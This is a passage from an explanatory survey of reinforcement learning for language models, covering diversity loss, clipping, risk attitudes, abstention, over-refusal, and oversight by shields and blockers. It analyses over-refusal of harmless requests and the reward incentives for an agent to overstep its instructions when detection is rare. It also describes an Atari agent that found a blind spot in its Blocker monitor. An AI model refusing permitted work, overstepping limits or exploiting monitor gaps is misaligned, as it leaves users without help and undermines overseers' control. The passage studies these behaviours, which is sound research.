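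| Huang and colleagues | No | Training on random samples | Drift apart by chance |

In the experiment with 1 and 2, the penalty was evidently too weak to stop one or both of these effects from changing the odds.

Two remedies change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues add a bonus to the reward for good answers that are rare under the reference model. The bonus is β ln(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)), where z is a common good answer and y is the rare one. If β is 0.1 and the reference model is 30 times as likely to give z as y, the bonus is 0.34, which makes the two answers equally likely in the best policy. Many runs with this bonus learned to give the answers 1 and 2 about equally often.

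Sinha and colleagues use *inverse probability scaling*, which divides each answer's reward by the share of attempts in the group that gave that answer. If six of eight attempts give one right answer and two give another, the rewards become 1.33 and 4, so the total reward for each answer is the same. In theory, this trains the model to produce each answer with probability proportional to its original reward. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled mostly on one region even with an entropy bonus, while the scaled version found all four. Scaling also reduced the distance from the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

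Scaling requires a way to decide when two attempts count as the same answer, which is simple for grid squares but hard for essays. Neither remedy can reward an answer that no attempt has produced.

### Separating the penalty from the reward

The table shows the best policy at different penalty weights for a model choosing among two right answers worth 1 point each and one wrong answer worth 0.

| | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
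|---|---|---|---|
| Common right answer | 30% | 53.2% | 96.8% |
| Rare right answer | 1% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| Wrong answer | 69% | 45.0% | 0.01% |
| Entropy | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.14 |

Without a reward, the model would stay at the reference. The reward moves it toward the right of the table, and the penalty slows that movement. Entropy falls to about a fifth of its starting value. All of that drop comes from eliminating the wrong answer, since the odds between the two right answers are 30 to 1 in every column.

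Huang and colleagues give the general formula:

H = h(ρ) + ρH₊ + (1 − ρ)H₋.

Here ρ is accuracy, H₊ and H₋ are the entropies of the right and wrong answers, and h(ρ) is the entropy of whether an answer is right, which is at most 0.69. In their experiments, H₋ was usually several times H₊, so total entropy falls as a model becomes more accurate, even if its right answers stay as varied as before. They think this partly explains the relation between entropy and accuracy that Cui and colleagues found. This effect can't explain falling pass@k, which requires some right answers to become rarer.

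An ordinary closeness penalty applies to both kinds of change. Huang and colleagues propose *conditional KL*, which penalizes only changes in the mix of right answers. If one right answer has become eight times as likely as in the reference and another only twice as likely, the method discourages the first and encourages the second. If both have become four times as likely, it applies no penalty, whereas the ordinary method would penalize both increases.

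In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with GRPO and each kind of penalty. A strong ordinary penalty severely limited the model's reward. Conditional KL reached higher accuracy while preserving about as much variety among correct answers. Without any penalty, the model did better on problems similar to its training set, but its performance collapsed on Apex 2025, a much harder set. This is fairly direct evidence that the penalty lowers accuracy on familiar problems but protects performance on much harder ones, though it comes from one small model.

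### PPO clipping as a second limit

PPO's clipping, which limits how far each round of updates moves the policy, restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. Suppose the ratio limit is 1.2 and a token in a successful answer starts the round at a probability of 0.01. Raising its probability above 0.012 in that round doesn't improve the objective any further. For a token that starts at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so clipping never restricts its rise.

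*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, identified this asymmetry as a cause of entropy collapse. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. DAPO raised the upper limit to 1.28, a change called *Clip-Higher*. It left the lower limit at 0.8 because lowering it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero.

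For a token with a probability of 0.01, the new limit is 0.0128. Small gains compound, so if training rewarded the token in every round, its probability would reach 0.5 in about 16 rounds, compared with about 22 under the old limit. Clipping matters only when a system updates the model several times on the same batch, because the ratio of new to old probability is exactly 1 on the first update. DAPO made 16 updates per batch.

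The DAPO team added its changes one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and measured average accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore attempts cut off for length | 36% |
| + Clip-Higher | 38% |
| + penalty that grows with excess length | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + skip questions with all or no attempts right | 50% |

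Clip-Higher contributed 2 of the 20 points, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem test. The order of the changes may matter, because each row includes all the changes above it. By default, the system had penalised attempts that reached the length limit, including ones whose reasoning was sound. The first change was to ignore those attempts, which added 6 points.

Later papers report that Clip-Higher slows the loss of entropy, but they differ on how much this helps. *DLER* (2025) found that clipped tokens tend to be improbable and to occur at points of high uncertainty, and that entropy dropped at first and then rose when the limit was higher. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used the method in long training runs and reported that it reduced premature collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account by practitioners, found that Clip-Higher alone only delayed the collapse.

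On hard problems, a higher limit can make entropy explode, as it did in runs described in *POPE* (2026). The model raised the probability of tokens such as "Wait" and "maybe" from its rare successes, which made what came next less certain, but it did not learn the successful solutions themselves. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao et al., 2026) replaces the sharp cut-off with weights that fade smoothly and push the policy back once it has gone too far.

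DAPO also dropped the closeness penalty, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. The ablation doesn't test this change separately, so it doesn't show how the penalty had affected performance. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, kept a penalty but updated the reference model during training, and report scores up to 6 points higher than DAPO's on AIME problems. Their method also corrects other parts of the algorithm, so the gain may not come only from how they handled the penalty. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that reasoning models must be trained without one, and updating the reference would let the model move far from its starting point.

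### Preference training and sameness

Chat models usually learn how to respond to users through preference training. People choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model is trained to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then raises the chat model's predicted reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is designed to reach the same optimum without a separate reward model.

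In an early controlled study, Kirk and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to summarise text. According to Shypula and colleagues, the models trained with PPO wrote less varied summaries than models trained only on examples, both in wording and in meaning, as measured by a neural network.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) traces the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. If a share p of people prefer one of two answers, the best policy gives that answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × p^(1/β). If 80% prefer it, the reference model gives both answers equal probability, and β is 0.1, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 4^10 to 1, or about a million to 1. The model then gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. The paper puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1.

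The reward causes this concentration, not the penalty. Without a penalty, the best policy would give the majority's answer every time, and with β at 1 it would reproduce the 80/20 split. A β of 0.1 is too weak to prevent much of the concentration. Slocum and colleagues' stronger objection is that a single coefficient sets the strength of two effects. KL divergence is a cross-entropy, which favours answers that the reference considers likely, minus an entropy, which favours variety. Raising β to get more variety therefore also keeps the model closer to the reference.

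They therefore give entropy its own weight, α, which makes the best policy proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α). With β at 0.1 and α at 0.2, the 80/20 preference turns into odds of about 1,000 to 1, which are still lopsided but a thousand times lower than before. In a test with short stories about a doctor, a model trained with DPO kept giving the doctor the same name. Doubling α relative to β made the stories more varied and damaged the text far less than raising the sampling temperature to 1.4, which filled some stories with non-words.

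Developers do not always want more variety. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement may be noise. Where disagreement is noise, favouring the majority view filters out mistakes.

Shypula and colleagues found that preference training can increase variety among good-quality outputs in both code and creative writing. They compared base, example-trained and preference-trained versions of Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In code, reinforcement learning was associated with less variety in wording and program structure, but not in what the programs did. In stories, preference training was associated with more varied wording. These were finished models whose training data differed along with the method, so the results don't show how much the reward or the penalty contributed.

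GX-Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, training one model, Qwen3-1.7B, on chat prompts with a reward model. GRPO raised the score for varied wording from 0.413 to 0.497 but lowered the score for varied meaning from 0.220 to 0.193. The number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96. Their bonus for rare good answers, combined with forward KL, raised that number to 4.62 but left the score for varied meaning at 0.193, the same as with GRPO.

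## Risk attitudes and willingness to act in language models

Preference training can make a chat model's answers more alike, and some economists argue that it also makes the model more cautious. A cautious model may turn down gambles whose odds it knows, which reflects its *risk attitude*, or it may decline to answer a question or take a step in a task unless it is confident of succeeding. A model can show one kind of caution without the other, just as a person who never bets may still answer every question in a quiz.

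### Staking ten dollars

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, gave 30 language models an imaginary $10 and asked how much they would stake on a bet with equal chances of doubling or losing the stake. Each model answered 100 times. The average stake ranged from $0.71 for Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat to the full $10 for baichuan-vicuna-7b, a small open model.

Because the bet is even, the average outcome is $10 whatever the stake. A risk-averse agent should stake nothing, a risk-seeking agent should stake everything, and a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer any amount. None of these attitudes favours $5, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both staked just under $5 on average and rarely staked much more or less, which may be because they were splitting the money in half.

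Ouyang and colleagues conclude that models have stable risk preferences, because the models that staked the most out of $10 also tended to stake the most out of larger sums. The ranking at $10 explained a little over half of the variation in the rankings at $100 and $500. Individual models could be much less consistent. Llama-2-70B-chat, for example, staked 7% of $10, 50% of $100 and 1% of $500.

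To find out whether alignment training affects these choices, the researchers fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B, training it a little further on examples from 178 pairs of questions and answers about harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty. They trained three models on one principle each and a fourth on all three. The percentages in the table leave out refusals to answer.

| Model | Calls itself risk-averse | Calls itself risk-neutral | Calls itself risk-loving | Average stake out of $10 |
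|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 15% | 4% | 81% | $6.98 |
| Harmless | 0% | 100% | 0% | $5.00 |
| Helpful | 1% | 99% | 0% | $4.98 |
| Honest | 33% | 66% | 1% | $4.62 |
| All three | 98% | 2% | 0% | $1.82 |

The model tuned on all three principles also staked much less than the untuned model when it had $100 or $500. For the other three models, the differences at those sums were small enough to be due to chance.

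The 98% figure is weaker evidence than the stakes, because a model's description of itself is a poor predictor of what it will do. Across the 30 original models, whether a model usually called itself risk-loving explained less than 3% of the variation in individual stakes.

### Preference, instruction-following or damage

Ouyang and colleagues then told each model that it was a risk-loving agent or a risk-averse agent and asked the $10 question again.

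| Model | Told nothing | Told it is risk-loving | Told it is risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | $6.98 | $6.16 | $5.52 |
| Harmless | $5.00 | $5.20 | $0.37 |
| Helpful | $4.98 | $5.31 | $1.82 |
| Honest | $4.62 | $4.96 | $1.94 |
| All three | $1.82 | $0.99 | $0.65 |

They interpret the bottom row as a lasting aversion to risk that instructions cannot easily override. But the untuned model barely responded to instructions either, and nobody would call it persistently risk-averse. Its two averages differ by 64 cents, which could easily be chance given how much its answers varied. It is more likely that the untuned model was poor at following instructions. It also got only 47% to 56% of the two-way test questions on harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty right, about what guessing would achieve.

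The harmless-only model staked $5.20 under one instruction and $0.37 under the other, so tuning may have changed the stakes partly by making the model more responsive to its prompt.

The model tuned on all three principles hardly responded to instructions about risk, and it staked less when told to love risk than when told nothing. A strong preference could explain why the model resisted the instruction, but not why its stake fell. The tuning may instead have damaged the model, so that it fell back on a stock answer.

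Another of the paper's experiments fits this explanation. The models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and predicted changes in capital spending on a scale from −1 to 1. The untuned model's predictions averaged 0.124, and those of the model tuned on all three principles averaged 0.001. Ouyang and colleagues call this excessive caution. But a score of 0 meant either "no change" or that the model had found no information, so a model that could no longer extract information from the transcripts would also average about 0. Any damage did not extend to every task, since the tuned model got nine of 25 questions right on an intelligence test, compared with seven for the untuned one.

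*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), the revised study, addresses some of these problems. It covers 50 models and five tasks, and its main tuning experiment starts from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions. It also uses a better bet, which wins two and a half times the stake with a probability of 33% and otherwise loses the stake, for an average gain of about 16 cents per dollar. A stake below $10 is therefore a sign of risk aversion or a mistake.

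This time the starting model followed its instructions. It staked $8.16 out of $10 when told it was risk-loving, $7.16 when told it was risk-neutral and $1.78 when told it was risk-averse. The version tuned on all three principles staked nothing in all three cases. The weak starting model of 2024 therefore can't fully explain the result, but damage from tuning still could, since a damaged model might also answer zero every time.

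In another task, the models divided money between a stock-market fund and Treasury bonds, scoring 10 if they put everything in the fund. The starting model scored 7.23, 4.32 and 3.56 under the three instructions, and the fully tuned one scored 3.92, 3.43 and 3.61. The tuned model still invested in the fund, but it seems to have lost much of its sensitivity to the instruction, since it took slightly more risk when told to be averse than when told to be neutral. Its score on a test of judging sentiment also fell from 70% to 17%, which Ouyang and colleagues say may have made it more pessimistic.

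They repeated the tuning on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a Llama model and a Qwen model, and report similar overall patterns. Sentiment scores hardly changed in those four models, so that kind of damage is unlikely to explain their caution. These results are the best evidence that the effect is not limited to one fragile model.

The size of the effect is less certain. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowers its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. They collected 500 answers per model, but each of the five models has only one change in its ethics score, so the estimate depends on five cases. Among the untuned models, an independent safety ranking explained only about 9% of the variation in two of the risk rankings.

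A useful control would be a model tuned on 178 ordinary questions and answers about topics such as cooking or geography. If it also became cautious or stopped following instructions, the cause would be the tuning procedure rather than the ethical content.

### Changing a model's risk attitude on purpose

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The models took a 13-question test that financial planners use, in which a higher score means more tolerance for risk. One question offers a choice between $1,000 in cash and gambles, the riskiest of which is a 5% chance of $100,000.

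| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt to take risks | Prompt to be cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

With a neutral prompt, the instruction-trained versions scored 2 to 4 points lower than their base models, a small shift towards caution. All four still counted as average. The training had a much larger effect on how far a prompt could move the score. The gap between the two prompted scores grew from 10 points to 27 for Llama and from 20 to 29 for Qwen. These results support the view that a base model's weak response to a stated risk attitude reflects poor instruction-following.

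Wang and colleagues also checked whether a model's choices between gambles followed any standard economic formula for valuing outcomes. The best formula predicted 94% of the choices made by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 70% of those made by its base model and 60% of those made by a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Guessing would be right about half the time. None of the formulas predicted the last model's choices well, so it makes little sense to describe that model by a single degree of risk aversion.

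In a further experiment, researchers trained models on choices generated by a target formula, so that a model would learn a particular client's risk attitude. This worked more reliably than putting instructions or examples in the prompt. A developer who finds that alignment training has made a model too cautious may therefore be able to correct it with more training.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths changed a model's attitude to risk without retraining it. They used a regression to find which of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's internal activations best predicted the preferences shown in its choices between gambles. The regression gave them a *steering vector*, a list of numbers to add to the activations while the model runs. Adding the vector made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A vector built by contrasting words about risk with words about safety had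 little effect on choices. The vectors derived from the model's own behaviour also influenced its choices in tasks quite unlike the original gambles, which suggests that its choices in different tasks partly share an internal cause.

A language model may be able to describe a person's risk attitude but fail to make choices that match it. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) asked two models to assess 400 invented people. Llama3-8B-Instruct classified 44% of the men and 4% of the women as risk-loving. When it had to choose between gambles and sure amounts on these people's behalf, its estimated risk attitude was almost the same for men and women. Liu and colleagues then trained the models to favour statements that matched each person's attitude, and report better results on complex tasks. However, the attitudes came from a model's own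 classifications, so the training taught the models to act consistently with the models' stereotypes, which may differ from what real investors want.

### Risk attitudes in 2026 models

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, found that most recent chat models turn down few favourable gambles when the stakes are abstract. This is evidence against the view that alignment training generally makes models risk-averse. The models chose between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which averages 10. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent (the sure amount a model values as much as the gamble) rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A model that gambles when offered 9 and takes the sure amount when offered 10 has a measured certainty equivalent of about 9.5, so GPT-5.6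 was as close to risk-neutral as the test could detect.

Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models calculate the gamble's average payoff, compare it with the sure amount and pick the larger. Older models came closer to risk neutrality when they could write out their reasoning or were shown all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. A calculation also gives the same answer however the question is worded, and rewording made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent, however, moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it was shown the sure amounts together or one at a time.

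The same models became more cautious with large sums of money. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when a gamble's average payoff was $10. At $10 million, it would accept a guaranteed payment about 8% below the gamble's average payoff. The figure was about 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash and 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral at every sum. A company that tested a model with small amounts and then let it manage a pension fund could find it more cautious than the tests suggested.

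Other papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about how stable these attitudes are. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse in a portfolio task, some much more than others, and that their preferences changed with the prompt. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) claims that certain models keep the same attitude across tasks as different as flying a drone and investing. Both could be right if some models consistently take more risk than others, even though the amount of risk they all take varies with the task.

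Some of the variation may reflect good judgement. In one of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, the model manages a teachers' pension fund and chooses between an investment that returns 5.5% a year and one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2%, an average of 7%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse here but close to neutral in most other scenarios. Claude Opus 5 explained its caution as many human fund managers would, by pointing out that pensions are fixed promises, so a shortfall does more harm than a surplus does good.

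Several models were also more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent fell from 9.60 tokens for itself to 7.76 for a human, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 9.10 to 7.98. GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 9.50. The more cautious models may be predicting what people want, since most people are risk-averse.

A low certainty equivalent may not indicate risk aversion. In another scenario, Claude Opus 5 could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. It chose the 14, although the gamble averages 45. It explained that it didn't value making decisions alone and that human review would catch its errors. If that is why it chose the 14, it wasn't giving up something it valued in exchange for certainty. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol treated independence as a quantity to maximise and preferred the gamble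 to a sure 34. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice.

### When to answer and when to abstain

In all these tests the model knew the odds. When it answers a factual question, it has to estimate its own chance of being right. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ. A model that is right with probability p averages

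p − λ(1 − p)

by answering. This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

The table applies the rule to an imaginary model that faces 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of the other 40.

| Penalty λ | Answer if confidence exceeds | Average score if it answers all 100 | Average score if it answers only the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
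| 0 | 0% | 66 | 54 |
| 1 | 50% | 32 | 48 |
| 3 | 75% | −36 | 36 |
| 9 | 90% | −240 | 0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model scores 12 more points by guessing but makes 34 errors on average instead of 6. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this incentive to guess is a major reason why models state falsehoods confidently. Most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so developers who train for high scores end up training models to guess. The paper proposes that evaluations penalise wrong answers and state in the instructions the confidence threshold below which a model should abstain.

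The threshold assumes a risk-neutral model. With λ at 3, a model that has an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering. It might still abstain if it is risk-averse, underestimates its chance of being right, or has learned to abstain on a whole type of question whatever the stated penalty. An overconfident model can instead answer when it should abstain. If it estimates an 80% chance of being right but is right only 60% of the time, it loses an average of 0.6 points per answer.

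An experimenter could separate these causes by first checking how often the model is right at each level of stated confidence. The experimenter could then offer it a plain gamble with the same odds, such as an 80% chance of gaining 1 point and a 20% chance of losing 3. If the model takes the gamble but won't answer a question on which it is 80% sure, risk aversion doesn't explain the refusal.

A model has to adjust its behaviour by degrees to use a stated penalty, and the experiments with gambles give only a rough idea of whether models can do this. In some of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, a poor outcome triggered a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Models that avoided the gamble in these scenarios did so consistently, and rewording the prompt moved their certainty equivalents by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale. Without a stated consequence, the shifts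 were 0.15 to 0.24. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that a definite consequence lets a model follow one rule, such as never risking the closure. Moving an answering threshold from 50% to 75% and then to 90% is harder, because the model has to weigh the penalty against its confidence each time.

A penalty for wrong answers can also hold back learning through the penalty trap, with "I don't know" as the safe route. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 30% of the time and could reach 80% with practice. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ and abstaining scores 0, answering initially scores better on average than abstaining only if λ is below about 0.43. A penalty of 1 therefore teaches the model to abstain. If it ends up answering only one time in 20, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains a right answer falls from 94% to 11%, and training has few right answers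 to reinforce.

### Refusing harmless requests

The answering rule also applies to requests that might be harmful. If helping with a harmless request scores 1, refusing scores 0 and helping with a harmful request scores −λ, the model should help when the probability that the request is harmless exceeds λ/(1 + λ). If helping with a harmful request is 99 times as bad as helping with a harmless one is good (λ = 99), that threshold is 99%. The model should then refuse requests with a 2% chance of being harmful, even though refusing 50 of them turns away 49 harmless requests on average to stop one harmful one.

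Refusal becomes *over-refusal* when the model overestimates the chance of harm or when its training exaggerates how bad that harm would be. If a developer penalises harmful answers but doesn't reward helpful ones, refusing everything is an optimal policy. Benchmarks that don't penalise wrong answers create the opposite problem, because a model then does best by answering everything.

Ouyang and colleagues (2024) asked 30 models 180 times each to describe their attitude to risk as investors. The question is harmless, but the models refused 47% of the time. GPT-4 refused 162 times and Llama-2-13B-chat three times. Some of these refusals were reasonable, such as replies that the model is an AI and has no investments. Models that refused more often also staked less. A model that refused 160 times staked, on average, about $1.90 less out of $10 than one that never refused.

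The tuned Mistral models did not follow this pattern. The untuned model refused to describe its attitude to risk 29 times out of 180. The model tuned on all three principles staked far less money than the untuned model but refused only once, and the model tuned only on harmlessness never refused. A developer therefore can't infer how cautious a model is about answering from how cautious it is with money, or the reverse.

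Mikaelson and colleagues report very high refusal rates for Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newer models, and describe this as more extreme risk aversion. But a model that refuses to choose gives up both the gamble and the sure amount, which a risk-averse agent would take. The refusals might come from a rule against making such decisions for people, or from a judgement that the scenario is objectionable. Ouyang and colleagues filled in missing stakes with the model's average, which hides refusals. Reporting refusals separately from choices would avoid both problems.

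### When overstepping pays

A model that works as an agent, carrying out a long task with tools, also has to decide whether to stay within its instructions. Suppose it succeeds 60% of the time if it does and 80% of the time if it oversteps them, and success is worth 1 point. Overstepping gains 0.2 points on average. If evaluators detect it with probability d and subtract a penalty F, it pays unless

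d × F > 0.2.

The table gives the smallest penalty that removes the gain, first when a detected agent keeps its point for success and then when it also loses that point.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if success still counts | Penalty needed if detection cancels success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | none |
| 20% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 20 | 19.2 |

A small advantage at each obstacle can add up to a gain of this size over a long task. An agent that gets past each of ten obstacles 95% of the time completes the task 60% of the time. If overstepping raises the rate to 98% per obstacle, the agent completes the task 82% of the time. With 20 obstacles, overstepping raises the completion rate from 36% to 67%, so the incentive to overstep is greater in the longer task. The longer task also creates more chances for the agent to get caught, and whether overstepping is still worthwhile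 depends on how closely anyone checks each step.

A penalty that is large enough on average may still fail to teach the agent anything. At a detection rate of 1%, a 30-point penalty reduces the reward by an average of 0.3 points per attempt, more than the 0.2 points gained by overstepping. But 61% of agents could overstep 50 times in a row without being caught. They would receive only the gain, so training would reinforce overstepping. More frequent detection with a smaller penalty would give the agent the same average loss and far more penalized attempts to learn from.

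If overstepping a limit slightly increases expected reward but carries a small chance of a large penalty, a risk-neutral agent would overstep and a risk-averse one would not. Mikaelson and colleagues raise the concern that risk-tolerant systems might evade oversight if the rewards were high enough. They also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict behaviour such as *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score without doing the intended task. All their gambles had even odds, whereas the most worrying cases combine a small probability with a very large gain or loss.

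A developer can tell from a log that an agent overstepped its instructions, but not why. The agent may have expected a higher reward, thought detection unlikely, misunderstood the limit or copied behaviour from its training text. To find out whether reinforcement learning caused the behaviour, the developer could give the same tasks to versions of the model saved before, during and after that training. If overstepping increased only during that training, and did not increase in a copy trained with reliable detection, the reward would be the likely cause. The developer could also vary the chance of detection stated to the agent. An agent that weighs gains against penalties should overstep less as the stated chance rises, while one that misunderstood the limit should behave much the same whatever the chance.

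## Oversight that approves, blocks or interrupts

An agent receives a penalty for overstepping only after it has acted, and only if someone notices. An overseer can also intervene earlier by blocking an action before it takes effect, stopping the agent partway through a task, or scoring each step on how useful it looks. The agent learns something different in each case, even if the overseer's judgement is the same.

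### Shields

A *shield* is a program that checks an agent's actions and lets only the safe ones through. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield before training starts. They need a precise safety rule and a model of what can happen in the agent's surroundings, but the model can leave out everything that doesn't affect safety.

One of their examples is a controller for a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. Up to six litres could therefore enter before the controller can close the valve, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Within such limits, the controller can look for the cheapest way to heat the water.

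Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the simplified model. The shield may therefore block actions that are safe in the real environment. If the inflow never exceeded 1 litre per second, for example, opening the valve at 94 litres would be harmless, but the shield would still forbid it. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) warns that a shield with errors can discard safe, optimal actions. As with certified safe sets, the developer's prior knowledge limits what the agent can try.

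### Whether blocked attempts count

A shield can remove unsafe actions from the agent's options, or it can replace an unsafe action with a safe one after the agent chooses. Either way, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions by itself.

Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the shield removes the first, which raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. Training then changes the logits of those two but not the first action's, because the agent never takes it. If training makes the second action 99 times as likely as the third and the developer then removes the shield, the first action has a probability of about 17%.

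Suppose the warehouse robot proposes the ledge, and the shield sends it along the long route instead, where it earns 36 points. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to score the proposal. If the robot gets the 36 points for proposing the ledge, it learns that the ledge is as good as the long route. It will keep proposing the ledge, which is harmless until someone switches off the shield. If the robot gets a penalty instead, it learns to stop proposing the ledge without ever falling. In either case, it gets no practice at crossing the ledge, so it doesn't learn to cross it safely.

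*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested policies with the shield switched off. Policies trained without feedback about blocked actions had not learned the safety rules. Penalizing blocked actions can help, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee a final policy free of unsafe actions. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training, whether or not training penalized blocked actions.

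When a safety system replaces an unsafe action, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises training the network that estimates the value of actions on the executed action, not only on the unsafe proposal. The benchmark in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this advice mixed support. Recording the safe action improved training when the system made the smallest change that would make the proposal safe, but impaired it when the system substituted a different action. The paper suggests that the policy would often have been unlikely to choose the substituted action, which makes it harder to learn from.

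### Human intervention in Atari games

Nobody can write down a precise safety rule for every task, so Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used a person's judgement instead in *Trial without Error*. They trained agents on three Atari games and chose one outcome in each to count as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

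For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set it to block doubtful actions too, since a missed catastrophe was worse than a false alarm. The Blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

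Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker oversaw them, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Saunders and colleagues also tested agents that received the penalty but were not blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any score the agent could earn, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate never seemed to reach zero.

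In Pong, agents kept attempting catastrophes because they forgot the penalty. Once an agent avoids the bottom of the screen, its recent experience no longer includes the penalty, and further updates to the network can make the forbidden move likely again. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of making that move varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Agents that were both blocked and penalised still attempted about 0.012 catastrophes per episode. When the researchers switched off learning, attempts fell to 0.003 per episode, and to zero if the agent also always took its most probable action. So even with a very large penalty, it was not safe to remove the Blocker while the agent was still learning.

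Blocking did not slow learning in these games. The blocked agents improved faster and earned much more reward than agents that were only penalised. They could do well without the forbidden actions. In Space Invaders, for example, a player can shoot a slit through a barrier and attack from behind it, but the agents did not appear to use this strategy, so forbidding it did not reduce their performance. In other tasks, agents may need the forbidden actions to do well.

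The Blocker's first version failed in Road Runner, a game in which an agent can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the easy first level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker did not detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. Because dying was still rewarded, exploration had in effect become a search for errors in the Blocker. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training examples and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20.

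The labour cost is

C = t × ρ × N,

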